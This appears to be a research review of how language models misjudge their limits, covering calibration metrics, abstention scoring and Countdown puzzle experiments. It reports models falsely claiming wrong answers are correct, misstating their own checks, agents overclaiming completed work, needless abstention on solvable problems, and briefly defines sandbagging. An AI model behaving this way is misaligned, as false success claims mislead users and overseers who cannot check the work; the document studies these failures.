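# The gap between what language models can solve and what they attempt

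## What does it mean for a model to misjudge its own limits?

When a problem is too hard for a language model, the useful response is usually to say so, perhaps along with any progress the model made. Models often present an answer as a solution instead. Researchers have studied this gap between what models can do and what they attempt under several names, including overconfidence, miscalibration and capability overreach. The gap matters most to people who rely on answers they cannot check.

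*Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Countdown, a puzzle in which the player adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides given numbers, using each at most once, to reach a target. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, was given the numbers 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9 and the target 0.3. It tried several approaches, then wrote an expression that equals 0.6 and stated that the result was 0.3. Guan and colleagues comment that the model should have acknowledged that it could not reach the target.

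The puzzle has an answer, since 9 ÷ (5 × 6) is 0.3 and (8 − 9 ÷ 6) ÷ 5 − 1 gives the same result using all five numbers. "I did not find a way" would therefore have been a good response, but claiming that there is no way would have been another mistake.

### Capability as a success rate

One failure is weak evidence about what a model can do. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers therefore pose the same problem many times and measure the *success rate*, the share of independent attempts that the model gets right. A model that answers correctly in 14 of 20 attempts has a success rate of 70%. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used this fraction as the ground truth about whether a model knows an answer.

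The *capability boundary* separates problems a model usually solves from problems it usually fails. If a model solves nine in ten Countdown puzzles with four numbers and one in ten with eight, its boundary lies somewhere between four and eight numbers. Guan and colleagues count a problem as solvable for a model when more than half of its sampled answers are correct. This threshold is a convention, and problems with success rates of 45% and 55% fall on opposite sides of it even though they differ little.

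What a model can solve also depends on how it is tested. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to give only the number. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out letter by letter in its reasoning, reliably gets the correct answer, 1. Room to reason, a calculator or a larger compute budget can each let a model solve a problem it otherwise couldn't, so a statement about what a model "cannot do" is incomplete unless it specifies the conditions.

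From here on, an *attempt* is a response that offers an answer or a finished piece of work as a solution, such as DeepSeek-R1's expression worth 0.6. An *abstention* is a response in which the model says that it does not know or could not solve the problem, for instance "I tried these combinations and none of them gave 0.3". Only the final response counts, so a model can reason for an hour and still abstain. An *overconfident attempt* is an attempt at a problem beyond the boundary, and a *needless abstention* is an abstention on a problem the model can usually solve. A fair assessment has to count both, because a model that always abstained would make no overconfident attempts but would be useless.

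A *confidence estimate* is the probability of success that a model states ("I am 80% sure"), or that researchers read from its outputs or internal activity. Such estimates can be good in two ways, and they can be good in one but not the other. *Calibration* means that the estimates match actual success rates, so the model solves about 70% of the tasks to which it gives 70% confidence. *Discrimination* means giving higher confidence to the tasks the model solves than to the ones it fails. Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

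Suppose a model solves 60 puzzles out of 100. If it gives every puzzle a 60% chance of success, it is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help predict which puzzles it will solve. If it gives 99% to the 60 it solves and 90% to the 40 it fails, it discriminates perfectly but is still wildly overconfident. The overconfident model is easier to fix. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) rescales a model's confidence to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions. This improves calibration without changing AUROC, a measure of discrimination, because the order of the estimates stays the same. Rescaling can't help the first model discriminate, because every puzzle would still get the same estimate.

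### Estimate, decision and report

In the 0.3 puzzle, DeepSeek-R1 may have overestimated its chances of success, or it may have estimated them reasonably and answered anyway. The example alone does not show which. The report was certainly wrong, since 0.6 is not 0.3. Errors in estimating, deciding and reporting are separate failures, and fixing one can leave the others in place. For example, better estimates do not help if they don't affect whether the model answers.

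Kumaran and colleagues separate a model's confidence from the rule that turns that confidence into an answer or an abstention, following research on human and animal decisions. They gave models factual questions with four options, plus a fifth option to abstain. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, they then altered the internal activity during the question, pushing it towards the pattern typical of high or low confidence. The model abstained less when pushed towards high confidence and more when pushed towards low confidence. So confidence affects whether a model abstains, at least on multiple-choice trivia and in a model that abstains at all. They excluded another model, Llama 3.1 70B, from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

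Two other experiments suggest different faults: failing to act on doubt, and overestimating the chance of success. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer and asked how confident they were. The models expressed doubt on hard questions but answered almost all of them anyway, even when the penalty reached 100 points. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models paid programming jobs, which they could accept or decline. The models' decisions roughly matched their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. The two results need not conflict, because the tasks differed. An explicit offer to accept or decline a job may lead a model to weigh its odds in a way that an exam question does not.

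A model's report can be wrong in its details as well as in its conclusion. In another Countdown puzzle from Guan and colleagues, the model had to make 17 from eight numbers and wrote an expression that used the 6 twice. It then checked its answer and reported that each number appeared only once. The same fault is harder to spot in the work of an *agent*, a model that uses tools over many steps, for example to read files and run code. An *overclaim* is an agent's report that work was done when the agent's own record shows it was not.

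### Neighbouring problems

Models also invent facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that never learned it can't work it out by reasoning. This limit is a *knowledge boundary*. Guan and colleagues chose the Countdown puzzle because it gives the solver all the information it needs. A search engine can supply a missing date, but a missing ability requires a better method or a better model. Models behave similarly at the limits of their knowledge and their ability, though, and much of the evidence about overconfident attempts comes from factual questions. Many real tasks require both knowledge and reasoning.

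Some questions have no answer for anyone, and a model that abstains on one of these is mostly judging the question, not its own ability. The field's vocabulary blurs the difference between questions that nobody can answer and questions that a particular model can't. Guan and colleagues, for example, call a puzzle "unsolvable" if the model under test gets it right no more than half the time. Experimental instructions can also blur the difference. Kumaran and colleagues encouraged abstention by warning the models that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

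"Refusal" also has two uses. Many papers use it for what this account calls abstention, but it more often means declining a request as harmful. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes refusal on safety grounds as resting on an implicit estimate of the probability of harm. It puts such refusal under the same heading as misjudged competence, because in both cases an estimate can be inaccurate. The quantities being estimated are still different, since a model may be able to answer a question that it declines as dangerous.

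Researchers use the term sandbagging for when a model deliberately fails a problem it could solve. Its success rate then understates its capability, so its measured limit is too low. Experiments on overconfidence generally assume that the model is trying to solve the problem.

### When an attempt is worth making

An attempt at a problem the model will probably fail can still be the right choice. A student who leaves a question blank when wrong answers cost nothing has thrown away a chance of a mark. Whether to answer depends on the odds and on the price of being wrong, and a simple scoring scheme makes the trade exact. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lose λ points, where λ is the *error penalty*. If the chance of success is p, the expected score of an attempt is

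p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ.

An abstention scores 0, so the attempt pays when p(1 + λ) is greater than λ, that is, when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

| Error penalty λ | Attempt pays above | Expected score at a 60% chance | Expected score at an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |

With λ = 0, any chance of being right justifies a guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that most popular tests of language models score answers this way. With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Barkan and colleagues used these stakes for their programming jobs, which paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. With λ = 3, a model should abstain even with a 60% chance of being right.

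Wang and colleagues derive the threshold in this form. Kalai and colleagues reach the same rule by starting from a desired confidence level t and setting the penalty at t/(1 − t), which is 3 for t = 0.75 (they mistakenly print 2). *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − τ points for a correct answer and takes away τ for a wrong one, which is the same ratio of penalty to reward. It rightly warns that such a rule supplies an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its true chance of success.

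Under this rule, the definition of the capability boundary also assumes that λ is 1, because it counts every attempt with a success rate below one half as overconfident. That is a reasonable default for comparing models, but when failure does very little harm, an attempt far beyond the boundary can be worth making.

In one such case from research mathematics, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models one run at each of 68 open conjectures, most of them posed by Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per run. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Four of the models resolved none. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and its other 66 runs ended without a verified proof.

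With two successes and 66 failures, the attempts are worthwhile if a failed run costs less than a thirty-third of what a success is worth. At $300 a run, a resolved conjecture must be worth about $10,000 to break even, which is roughly what Adamczewski and Bloom calculate each resolution cost. That price is easy to defend because they chose problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. It stays that low only because the checker catches the failures. If a model sent a mathematician 68 confidently worded proofs in ordinary prose, two of them right, somebody would have to read them all, and λ would be far higher at the same success rate.

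The 3% is an average over problems that varied widely in difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom later gave Astra more runs, some with larger budgets. Counting the original runs, it resolved one of the two conjectures in all six runs and the other in all four. It resolved two more conjectures in one run out of three each. On 56 others, it failed in all 172 completed runs. A model that was good at telling which conjectures it could resolve could have saved most of that money.

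### From trivia to long tasks

Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic framed this research in 2022 by asking whether models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. In one test, the model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. In another, they trained the model to predict, from the question alone, the probability that it would answer correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". Models trained to do this on trivia could still partly predict their success on arithmetic, programming and story completion, but their probabilities on those tasks were poorly calibrated.

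A model could do well on such a test just by learning which questions are hard for everybody. Kadavath and colleagues therefore compared two models of similar ability with different training data, and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. This suggests some self-knowledge beyond the ability to recognize generally hard questions.

Most of the work that followed stayed with factual questions, or asked for confidence only after the model had answered. Guan and colleagues extended the question to reasoning puzzles, and Barkan and colleagues to programming, including software repairs that take an agent dozens of steps. Trying a trivia question takes almost no time or money, but a long task uses up both whether or not it succeeds, so an estimate is most useful before the work begins. The agent may also need to revise its estimate along the way, because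 stopping halfway through a repair can be reasonable even if starting it was too. Barkan and colleagues therefore asked their agents for a new estimate after every use of a tool, up to 70 times in a single task.

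## How is the gap between capability and behaviour measured?

Researchers measure this gap in two ways. One is to find a model's success rate on each problem and check whether it attempts the ones it usually fails, as Guan and colleagues did with Countdown puzzles. The other is to ask the model for its probability of success and compare that with its results, as Barkan and colleagues did with programming tasks. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same model. If a model estimates a 20% chance of success, answers anyway and is right a fifth of the time, its confidence estimates are accurate, but its behaviour is still poor wherever a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

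### Comparing attempts with success rates

Researchers first label each problem as solvable or unsolvable for the model under test. Every response then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the problem is solvable and whether the model attempts it. For example, on a test with 60 solvable and 40 unsolvable problems, a model might attempt 57 of the solvable ones and 28 of the unsolvable ones.

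| | Model attempts | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 60 solvable problems | 57 (right to attempt) | 3 (needless abstention) |
| 40 unsolvable problems | 28 (overconfident attempt) | 12 (right to abstain) |

Guan and colleagues summarise such a table with two rates. *Refusal recall* is the share of unsolvable problems on which the model abstains, here 12/40, or 30%. *Capability loss* is the share of solvable problems on which it abstains, here 3/60, or 5%. Readers need both rates, because a model that always abstained would score 100% on each. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, also measures both kinds of error.

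The raw counts are harder to interpret because their ratio partly reflects how hard the test was. This model made 28 overconfident attempts and 3 needless abstentions, a ratio of about nine to one. On a test with 90 solvable problems and 10 unsolvable ones, the same model with the same two rates would average 7 overconfident attempts and 4.5 needless abstentions, a ratio of less than two to one.

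Guan and colleagues also use two measures that ignore the labels and look only at how the responses turned out. Suppose 52 of the model's 85 attempts were correct and 33 were wrong, with 15 abstentions. The *futile rate* is the share of responses without a correct answer in which the model gave a wrong one instead of abstaining:

33 / (33 + 15) = 69%.

The *reliability score* gives one point for a correct answer, half a point for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer:

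(52 + 0.5 × 15) / 100 = 0.595.

The reliability score is the error-penalty scheme with λ = 1 in different units. Under that scheme the model scores 52 − 33 = 19 points, or 0.19 per question, and (1 + 0.19)/2 is 0.595. The reliability score therefore penalises a wrong answer as much as it rewards a correct one. With λ = 3, the same responses would score 52 − 99 = −47 points, and the model would have done better to abstain on every question.

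Very different models can get similar reliability scores. On Sudoku puzzles, Guan and colleagues report 0.50 for the original Qwen3-8B, which solved 47% of them, and 0.48 for a fine-tuned version that abstained on 95% and solved none. (Their formula actually gives 0.52 for the original model, but the scores are still close.)

A different weakness of the futile rate is that it improves when a model abstains needlessly. If the model in the example had abstained on 20 of the problems it got right, its futile rate would have fallen from 69% to 33/68, or 49%. The rate also counts failures on problems that were worth attempting. If the model succeeded on 49 of its 57 attempts at solvable problems and 3 of its 28 attempts at unsolvable ones, then 8 of the 33 answers counted as futile were on problems it usually solves.

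Refusal recall can be low even when a solver behaves well. Countdown answers are easy to check, so an ideal solver would search for an expression, test it, and answer only if it worked. On a puzzle with a 40% success rate, this solver would answer correctly in 40% of runs and abstain in the rest. But the puzzle counts as unsolvable, so each correct answer would count as an overconfident attempt, and refusal recall on such puzzles would be only 60%. The futile rate would be zero, which is a good reason to report both measures.

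In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) use a version of the two rates that takes less computation. They have each model answer a question once, always choosing the most likely next word so that the answer is reproducible, and label the question by whether that answer was correct. They then add a monitor that makes the model abstain when it looks likely to fail. *Hard abstention* is how often the model now abstains on questions it had got wrong, and *false-positive abstention* is how often it abstains on questions it had got right. These correspond to refusal recall and capability loss, except that they use one answer per question instead of a success rate.

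Frequent abstentions can hide what a model is able to solve. Suppose a model declines a problem in six runs out of ten and solves it in the other four. If researchers count the abstentions as failures in the success rate, they will label the problem unsolvable and credit the model with six good decisions to abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) addresses this in its study of models trained with different error penalties. It tests their abstentions by giving the same problems to a stand-in, the λ = 0 model, which almost never abstains.

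On MATH, a set of competition problems, the λ = 0 model solved a third of the problems on which the λ = 1 model abstained. Some of those abstentions were probably needless, although the two models' abilities may differ. The λ = 10 model abstained on about a third of all the problems, and the λ = 0 model solved 75% of these. With a penalty of 10, however, an attempt raises the expected score only if its chance of success is above 91%, so many of these abstentions were the right choice under the scoring rule.

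Several abstention benchmarks measure whether a model notices that a question has no answer as posed, rather than the gap between what it can solve and what it attempts. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets, contains only answerable and unanswerable questions. It has no class for sound questions that are too hard for the model, so a model that honestly gives up on one appears to have made a mistake. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) reports the share of solvable problems a model answers correctly and the share of unsolvable problems it identifies as unsolvable. A model could do well at identifying unsolvable problems without ever admitting that a solvable one was too hard for it.

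### Comparing confidence with outcomes

When a model gives a probability of success for each task, the simplest measure is the *overconfidence gap*, which is the average predicted probability minus the actual success rate. If a model predicts a 75% chance of success on every task and succeeds on half of them, the gap is 25 points. One attempt per task is enough, because good and bad luck largely cancel out over many tasks. Barkan and colleagues used 1,140 Python tasks in their first experiment, and with that many, chance will rarely move the overall success rate by more than three points.

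Errors in opposite directions also cancel, however. Suppose a model gives half its tasks a 90% chance and solves 70% of them, and gives the other half 30% and solves 50%. Its average prediction and its average success are both 60%, so the gap is zero even though the estimates are 20 points off in each half. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is designed to catch this. Researchers sort the estimates into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and find the distance between average confidence and success rate in each one. They then average the distances, weighting each bin by its share of the tasks:

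ECE = Σ (tasks in bin / all tasks) × |average confidence in bin − success rate in bin|.

For the model above, ECE is 20 points. Errors can still cancel within a bin, so the result depends somewhat on where the researchers set its edges.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between each estimate s and the outcome c, where c is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (s − c)².

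A lower score is better. The model that always says 75% is off by 0.25 when it succeeds and by 0.75 when it fails. Squaring and averaging these errors gives a score of 0.5 × 0.0625 + 0.5 × 0.5625 = 0.3125. If the model lowers every estimate to 50%, the score falls to 0.25 and the overconfidence gap disappears. The estimates are then perfectly calibrated, but they still don't distinguish the tasks the model will solve from those it will fail.

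AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. This model's estimates are all the same, so every comparison is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5 both before and after the correction.

The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a model that can tell its successes from its failures can score worse than one that cannot. Of the two models compared earlier, which each solve 60 puzzles out of 100, the one that gives every puzzle a 60% chance has a Brier score of 0.24. The one that gives 99% to the puzzles it solves and 90% to those it fails has a worse score, 0.324.

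### Judging one response or the model's success rate

The Brier score and AUROC, as described so far, compare each estimate with a single outcome, but a model may solve a problem on one run and fail on the next. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, therefore distinguish two targets. *Response calibration* is agreement between confidence and the correctness of one particular response. *Capability calibration* is agreement between confidence and the model's *expected accuracy* on the question, meaning the share of correct responses it would give over unlimited attempts. If μ stands for the expected accuracy, then

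capability Brier score = (1/N) Σ (s − μ)².

The ideal estimates differ too. The best estimate for a particular response is 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong. The best estimate for the question as a whole is μ, which is 70% for a model that solves a puzzle in seven runs out of ten, whatever happens on the next run.

A short calculation connects the two scores. For one question, the outcome is 1 with probability μ and 0 with probability 1 − μ, so the average squared error against single responses is

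μ(1 − s)² + (1 − μ)s² = (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ).

The term (s − μ)² is the capability error. The term μ(1 − μ) is the variance caused by the model's randomness, and changing the estimate for the question cannot reduce it. Averaging over a dataset gives Yang and colleagues' main theorem, that the capability Brier score equals the expected response Brier score minus the average variance.

The model that gives 75% for every task could succeed on half of them because it has a 50% chance of solving each one, or because it always solves half and never solves the rest.

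| | Every task has a 50% success rate | Half always succeed, half always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Response Brier score at 75% | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| Capability Brier score at 75% | 0.0625 | 0.3125 |
| Response Brier score at 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Capability Brier score at 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

A model that estimates a 50% chance of success on every task is exactly right if that is its true chance on each one. If it is instead certain to solve some tasks and certain to fail the rest, the same estimate doesn't show which are which. Its response Brier score is the same in both cases, and its AUROC is 0.5 in both.

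AUROC can also be well below 1 even when a model's confidence estimates are exactly right. Suppose a model has a success rate of 80% on each task in one half of a test and 20% on each task in the other half, and its confidence estimates match these rates. Its AUROC is only 0.8, because it fails some tasks in the first half and solves some in the second. AUROC is therefore hard to compare between tests unless their success rates have a similar spread.

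Yang and colleagues estimated expected accuracy by sampling 100 responses per question from three open models on seven datasets of trivia, mathematics and exam questions. A single response was a poor guide to expected accuracy. On TriviaQA, the questions that Olmo-3-7B-Instruct got wrong in one sampled response had expected accuracies across the full range from 0 to 1.

The difference strongly affects predictions about repeated attempts. If a model's success rate is μ, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − μ)^k, so a model with a 10% success rate has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. Someone who saw one failure and estimated the success rate as zero would predict no successes.

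Yang and colleagues measured this error for Qwen3-8B on 500 problems from MATH. When they predicted success within 64 attempts by knowing whether one response was right, the mean squared error was 0.154. The error fell to 0.013 when they used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict expected accuracy from the model's internal activity as it reads the question. The probe's advantage was less consistent on AIME, a harder competition. For two of the three models, it predicted success within four attempts less accurately than knowing whether one response was right.

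The same estimates can help divide a fixed number of attempts among many questions, if a checker can recognise a correct answer. After k attempts at a question with success rate μ, one more adds μ(1 − μ)^k to the expected number solved. A second attempt at a question with a 90% success rate adds 0.09, while a first attempt at one with a 20% success rate adds 0.2, so the harder question should get the attempt. In Yang and colleagues' tests, allocating attempts by true expected accuracy worked best. Using the probe's estimates or the models' stated confidence often did better than giving every question the same number of attempts.

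Changing the target does not usually change which method of estimating confidence looks best. Yang and colleagues compared the probe with two ways of asking the model about its chances, across 21 combinations of model and dataset. In six of the 21, scoring against single responses could change which method ranked first. For gpt-oss-20b, the top method changed at most 12% of the time on any dataset. By the capability Brier score, stated confidence generally worked best for gpt-oss-20b, and the probe generally worked best for the other two models.

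A probe can also get a low capability Brier score because nearly every question in the test is too hard for the model. Qwen3-8B's expected accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, was 3%, so an estimate close to zero for every question would score well. The probe scored 0.03 there, against 0.31 for random guesses. Its estimates reflected how hard the questions were overall but gave almost no information about which ones the model could answer, since their rank correlation with the expected accuracies was also 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match in order and 0 is no relation.

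Expected accuracy is useful for deciding whether to start a task, but to decide whether to submit a finished answer, a model needs the probability that this particular answer is correct. For example, when DeepSeek-R1 gave 0.3 as the value of an expression equal to 0.6, its usual success rate on that puzzle was irrelevant because it could check the expression itself.

### Sources of error

The choice of a one-half cut-off matters more when more problems have success rates near one half. If nearly all success rates are close to 0 or 1, almost any cut-off gives the same result.

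Small samples cause some problems to be misclassified. Guan and colleagues draw eight responses per question, so a problem needs at least five correct answers to count as solvable. A problem with a true success rate of 40% would reach five, and be wrongly counted as solvable, about 17% of the time.

| True success rate | Labelled solvable with 8 samples | Labelled solvable with 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
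| 20% | 1% | under 1% |
| 40% | 17% | 2% |
| 50% | 36% | 46% |
| 60% | 59% | 97% |
| 80% | 94% | over 99% |

These errors more often label solvable problems as unsolvable than the reverse. A problem counts as solvable only if more than half of the eight answers are correct, so a tie counts as unsolvable. A problem with a 60% success rate gets the wrong label 41% of the time, compared with 17% for a problem with a 40% success rate. If a model attempts nearly everything, this imbalance tends to inflate its count of overconfident attempts. Using an odd number of samples would remove the imbalance.

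Taking more samples makes a measured success rate more precise, but only slowly, because its standard error is the square root of μ(1 − μ)/k, where μ is the true rate and k is the number of samples. For a problem with a true rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 35 percentage points either way with eight samples and 10 points with 100. Narrowing it to five points would take 385 samples. Yang and colleagues chose 100 because their Brier scores and rankings of methods were already stable at that number.

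Sampling noise also inflates capability Brier scores by an average of μ(1 − μ)/k per question. With eight samples and a true success rate of 50%, this adds 0.031, half as much as a real 25-point error in confidence would add. Yang and colleagues correct for it by subtracting m(1 − m)/(k − 1) from each squared error, where m is the measured success rate. The correction is the same for every method tested on the same responses, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

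A model guessing at random on a multiple-choice test still gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues consider correctness a noisier sign of solvability on GPQA, a multiple-choice science exam, than on mathematics problems with open answers. Guessing especially affects their single-answer labels, because one lucky guess makes a question count as solvable.

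The limit on response length also affects what a test records, because the same failure can appear as an unfinished response under a low limit and as a confident wrong answer under a higher one. On questions that Zhang and colleagues' four models got wrong, 97% to 100% of the outputs hit a limit of 2,048 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. When the researchers raised the limit to each model's maximum, between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, every output finished, at an average length of 5,000 to 6,000 tokens. Guan and colleagues' formulas count every response as correct, a refusal or incorrect, with no separate category for one that runs out of tokens, although a response with no answer is less likely to mislead anyone than a false claim of success.

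Changing the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, had a smaller effect in Yang and colleagues' tests, moving average accuracy by little more than a percentage point. The ranking of questions by success rate was less stable on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, where the rank correlation between temperatures fell as low as 0.64. Most success rates there were close to 1, so tiny changes could reorder the questions.

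Prompts can influence confidence estimates. In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues told models that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". In their job experiment, they told models to treat an accepted job that failed as a sign of overconfidence. These instructions encourage caution, so the measured gaps may differ from those a plain question would produce. The prompt also has to make clear what the model is predicting. The job offers specified a single attempt without written reasoning, since a model that expected time to reason could sensibly give a higher estimate.

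If a model can reason privately before it predicts whether it will succeed at a short programming task, it may solve the task and check the solution first. Its answer then reports a result rather than predicting one. Barkan and colleagues prevented this in their first two experiments by setting the reasoning budget to zero. However, this is an unusual condition for reasoning models, and both their success rates and their estimates might be different with reasoning switched on.

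Barkan and colleagues' third experiment used software repairs that a model cannot complete in hidden reasoning alone because they require many tool calls. Agents finished at different times, so the researchers carried each agent's last estimate forward to the remaining steps after it submitted its work. The average at step 60 therefore includes agents that had submitted long before, and any change in the average between two late steps comes only from the agents still working.

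The choice of tasks can also make discrimination look more like self-knowledge than it is. For most models in the job experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. This let them give all the models the same jobs with an even chance of success. But it excluded the tasks on which the models differed, so a model could score well by recognising which tasks were hard for all the models.

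## Do models attempt problems they cannot solve?

In their Countdown experiment, Guan and colleagues directly compare what models attempt with what they can solve as the problems get harder. The puzzle needs no outside knowledge, so a failure must come from the search or the arithmetic.

Researchers can also make the puzzle harder without changing its subject by including more numbers. One way to solve it is to pick two numbers, replace them with the result of an operation, and repeat until one number is left. Each pair gives up to six results, since order matters for subtraction and division. With three numbers, there are 3 × 6 = 18 possible first steps and 6 possible second steps, or 108 sequences. With eight numbers, there are about 440 billion, although many of them amount to the same expression. A solver can try every sequence with three numbers, but with eight it needs a shortcut or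 luck.

### Puzzles with three to eight numbers

Guan and colleagues tested five open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B from Alibaba, gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-V3.2. (The number before the first B in a name is the model's size in billions of parameters.) Each model reasoned at length about puzzles with three to eight numbers. In one condition the researchers only posed the puzzle, and in the other they also encouraged the model to admit when it could not solve it.

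Without that encouragement, the models almost never abstained. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed signs of doubt in fewer than 1% of its responses, and the others showed none. Yet Qwen3-8B got more than 65% of the eight-number puzzles wrong.

On its own this is weak evidence of misjudgement, because nobody had told the models that they could give up. A model might treat a request for an expression as an instruction to produce one, even a doubtful one. The invitation to abstain removes that explanation, but it reduced futile attempts surprisingly little, and over 80% of them remained on the hardest puzzles.

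The models responded very differently to the invitation to abstain. gpt-oss-120b still never abstained, while Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3.2 abstained noticeably more often. These two were the largest models tested, but size can't fully explain the difference, because the much smaller Qwen3-32B also abstained sometimes. Guan and colleagues conclude that models overreach regardless of scale. That conclusion fits the results from the plain prompt better than those from the prompt that invited abstention, where some models clearly could abstain but did not until asked.

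The researchers also sorted Qwen3-32B's results by whether the model could usually solve the puzzle. In 20% of cases, it attempted a puzzle it usually could not solve, and in 3.4% it abstained from one it usually could. The ratio between these figures depends partly on how many of the puzzles were too hard. The figures presumably come from the condition that invited abstention, since they include abstentions.

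As the puzzles got harder, Qwen3-32B abstained on a smaller share of the puzzles it usually failed (its refusal recall fell from 100% to 30%) and a larger share of those it usually solved (its capability loss rose from 0% to 10%). The 100% may rest on very few puzzles, since a model of this size should fail few puzzles with three numbers, so the figures for the hardest level are more informative.

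A threefold difference isn't a uniform shift towards abstaining, though Guan and colleagues describe it as one. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 hard puzzles and can't solve the other 60. At these rates it would abstain correctly on 18 puzzles and needlessly on 4, so most of its abstentions would be justified. But it would abstain far too rarely, making overconfident attempts at 42 of the 60 puzzles it couldn't solve.

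### Three forms of failure

The researchers found three forms of *futile reasoning*, their term for long, fruitless work on a problem beyond the model's ability. The most common is *specious reasoning*, a derivation that looks sound but contains a small error. It accounted for 57% to 68% of the failures, depending on difficulty.

The expression that used the number 6 twice is an example. The model had to make 17 from 8, 12, 74, 88, 74, 67, 10 and 6. It built 50 as 8 × 6 + 12 ÷ 6, subtracted that from 67, and got rid of the leftover numbers by multiplying them by 74 − 74, which is zero. This was a clever plan, and a version of it works:

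74 − 67 + 10 + 12 × (88 − 74 − 8 − 6) = 17.

In *endless generation*, which made up 30% to 40% of failures, the model keeps proposing new combinations and never settles on an answer. One model had to make 168 from 58, 89, 15, 47, 37, 84, 86 and 70. It kept splitting 168 into sums such as 86 + 82 and 70 + 98, and rejecting each one because it couldn't make the second number, until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

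That puzzle has a solution that needs only addition and subtraction. The eight numbers add up to 486, which is 318 too many. Subtracting a number instead of adding it lowers the total by twice that number, so the solver needs numbers that add up to 159. These are 89 and 70:

58 + 15 + 47 + 37 + 84 + 86 − 89 − 70 = 168.

*Degenerate repetition*, in which the model loops through the same steps, fell from 13% of failures to 2% as difficulty rose. In the example that Guan and colleagues give, the model had to make 275 from 37, 97, 3, 51, 3, 66, 38 and 3. It correctly worked out that the numbers add up to 298, which is 23 too many. Since 23 is odd, no mixture of plus and minus signs can remove it, and the puzzle needs a multiplication or a division. One answer is

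3 × 97 − (66 − 51) − (38 − 37) + 3 − 3 = 275.

After more than 50 failed attempts, the model gave (97 + 66 + 51 + 38 + 37) − (3 + 3 + 3), which equals 280, and claimed that it equals 275. This answer could also count as specious reasoning, so the percentages depend somewhat on how the researchers sorted responses that fit more than one category.

Guan and colleagues interpret the growing share of specious reasoning as models fabricating increasingly sophisticated justifications to keep up a facade. The share could also grow because an expression with eight numbers has more places to make a mistake than one with three, and is harder to check. The shares are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

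Qwen3-32B's overconfident attempts also used two to three times as many tokens as its abstentions. The abstentions clustered around a typical length, while the overconfident attempts had a long tail. Some of the difference may come from puzzle difficulty, because hard puzzles take longer to work through and are also the ones on which the model was least likely to abstain when it should have.

### How far the Countdown result reaches

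All of this evidence comes from open-weight models released in 2025 and tested on one type of puzzle, and the detailed comparison of attempts with ability covers only Qwen3-32B. Guan and colleagues also ran smaller models on other tests, as baselines for a training method that rewards abstention over wrong answers, and the results for the untrained models allow a partial check.

| Untrained model and test | Correct | Abstained | Wrong or unfinished |
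|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Countdown | 60% | 14% | 26% |
| Qwen3-14B, Countdown | 63% | 8% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B, Sudoku | 47% | 11% | 43% |
| Qwen3-14B, Sudoku | 51% | 19% | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 60% | 0% | 40% |

(Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding. For AIME and GPQA the researchers give accuracy and the reliability score, and the abstention rate is twice the difference between them.)

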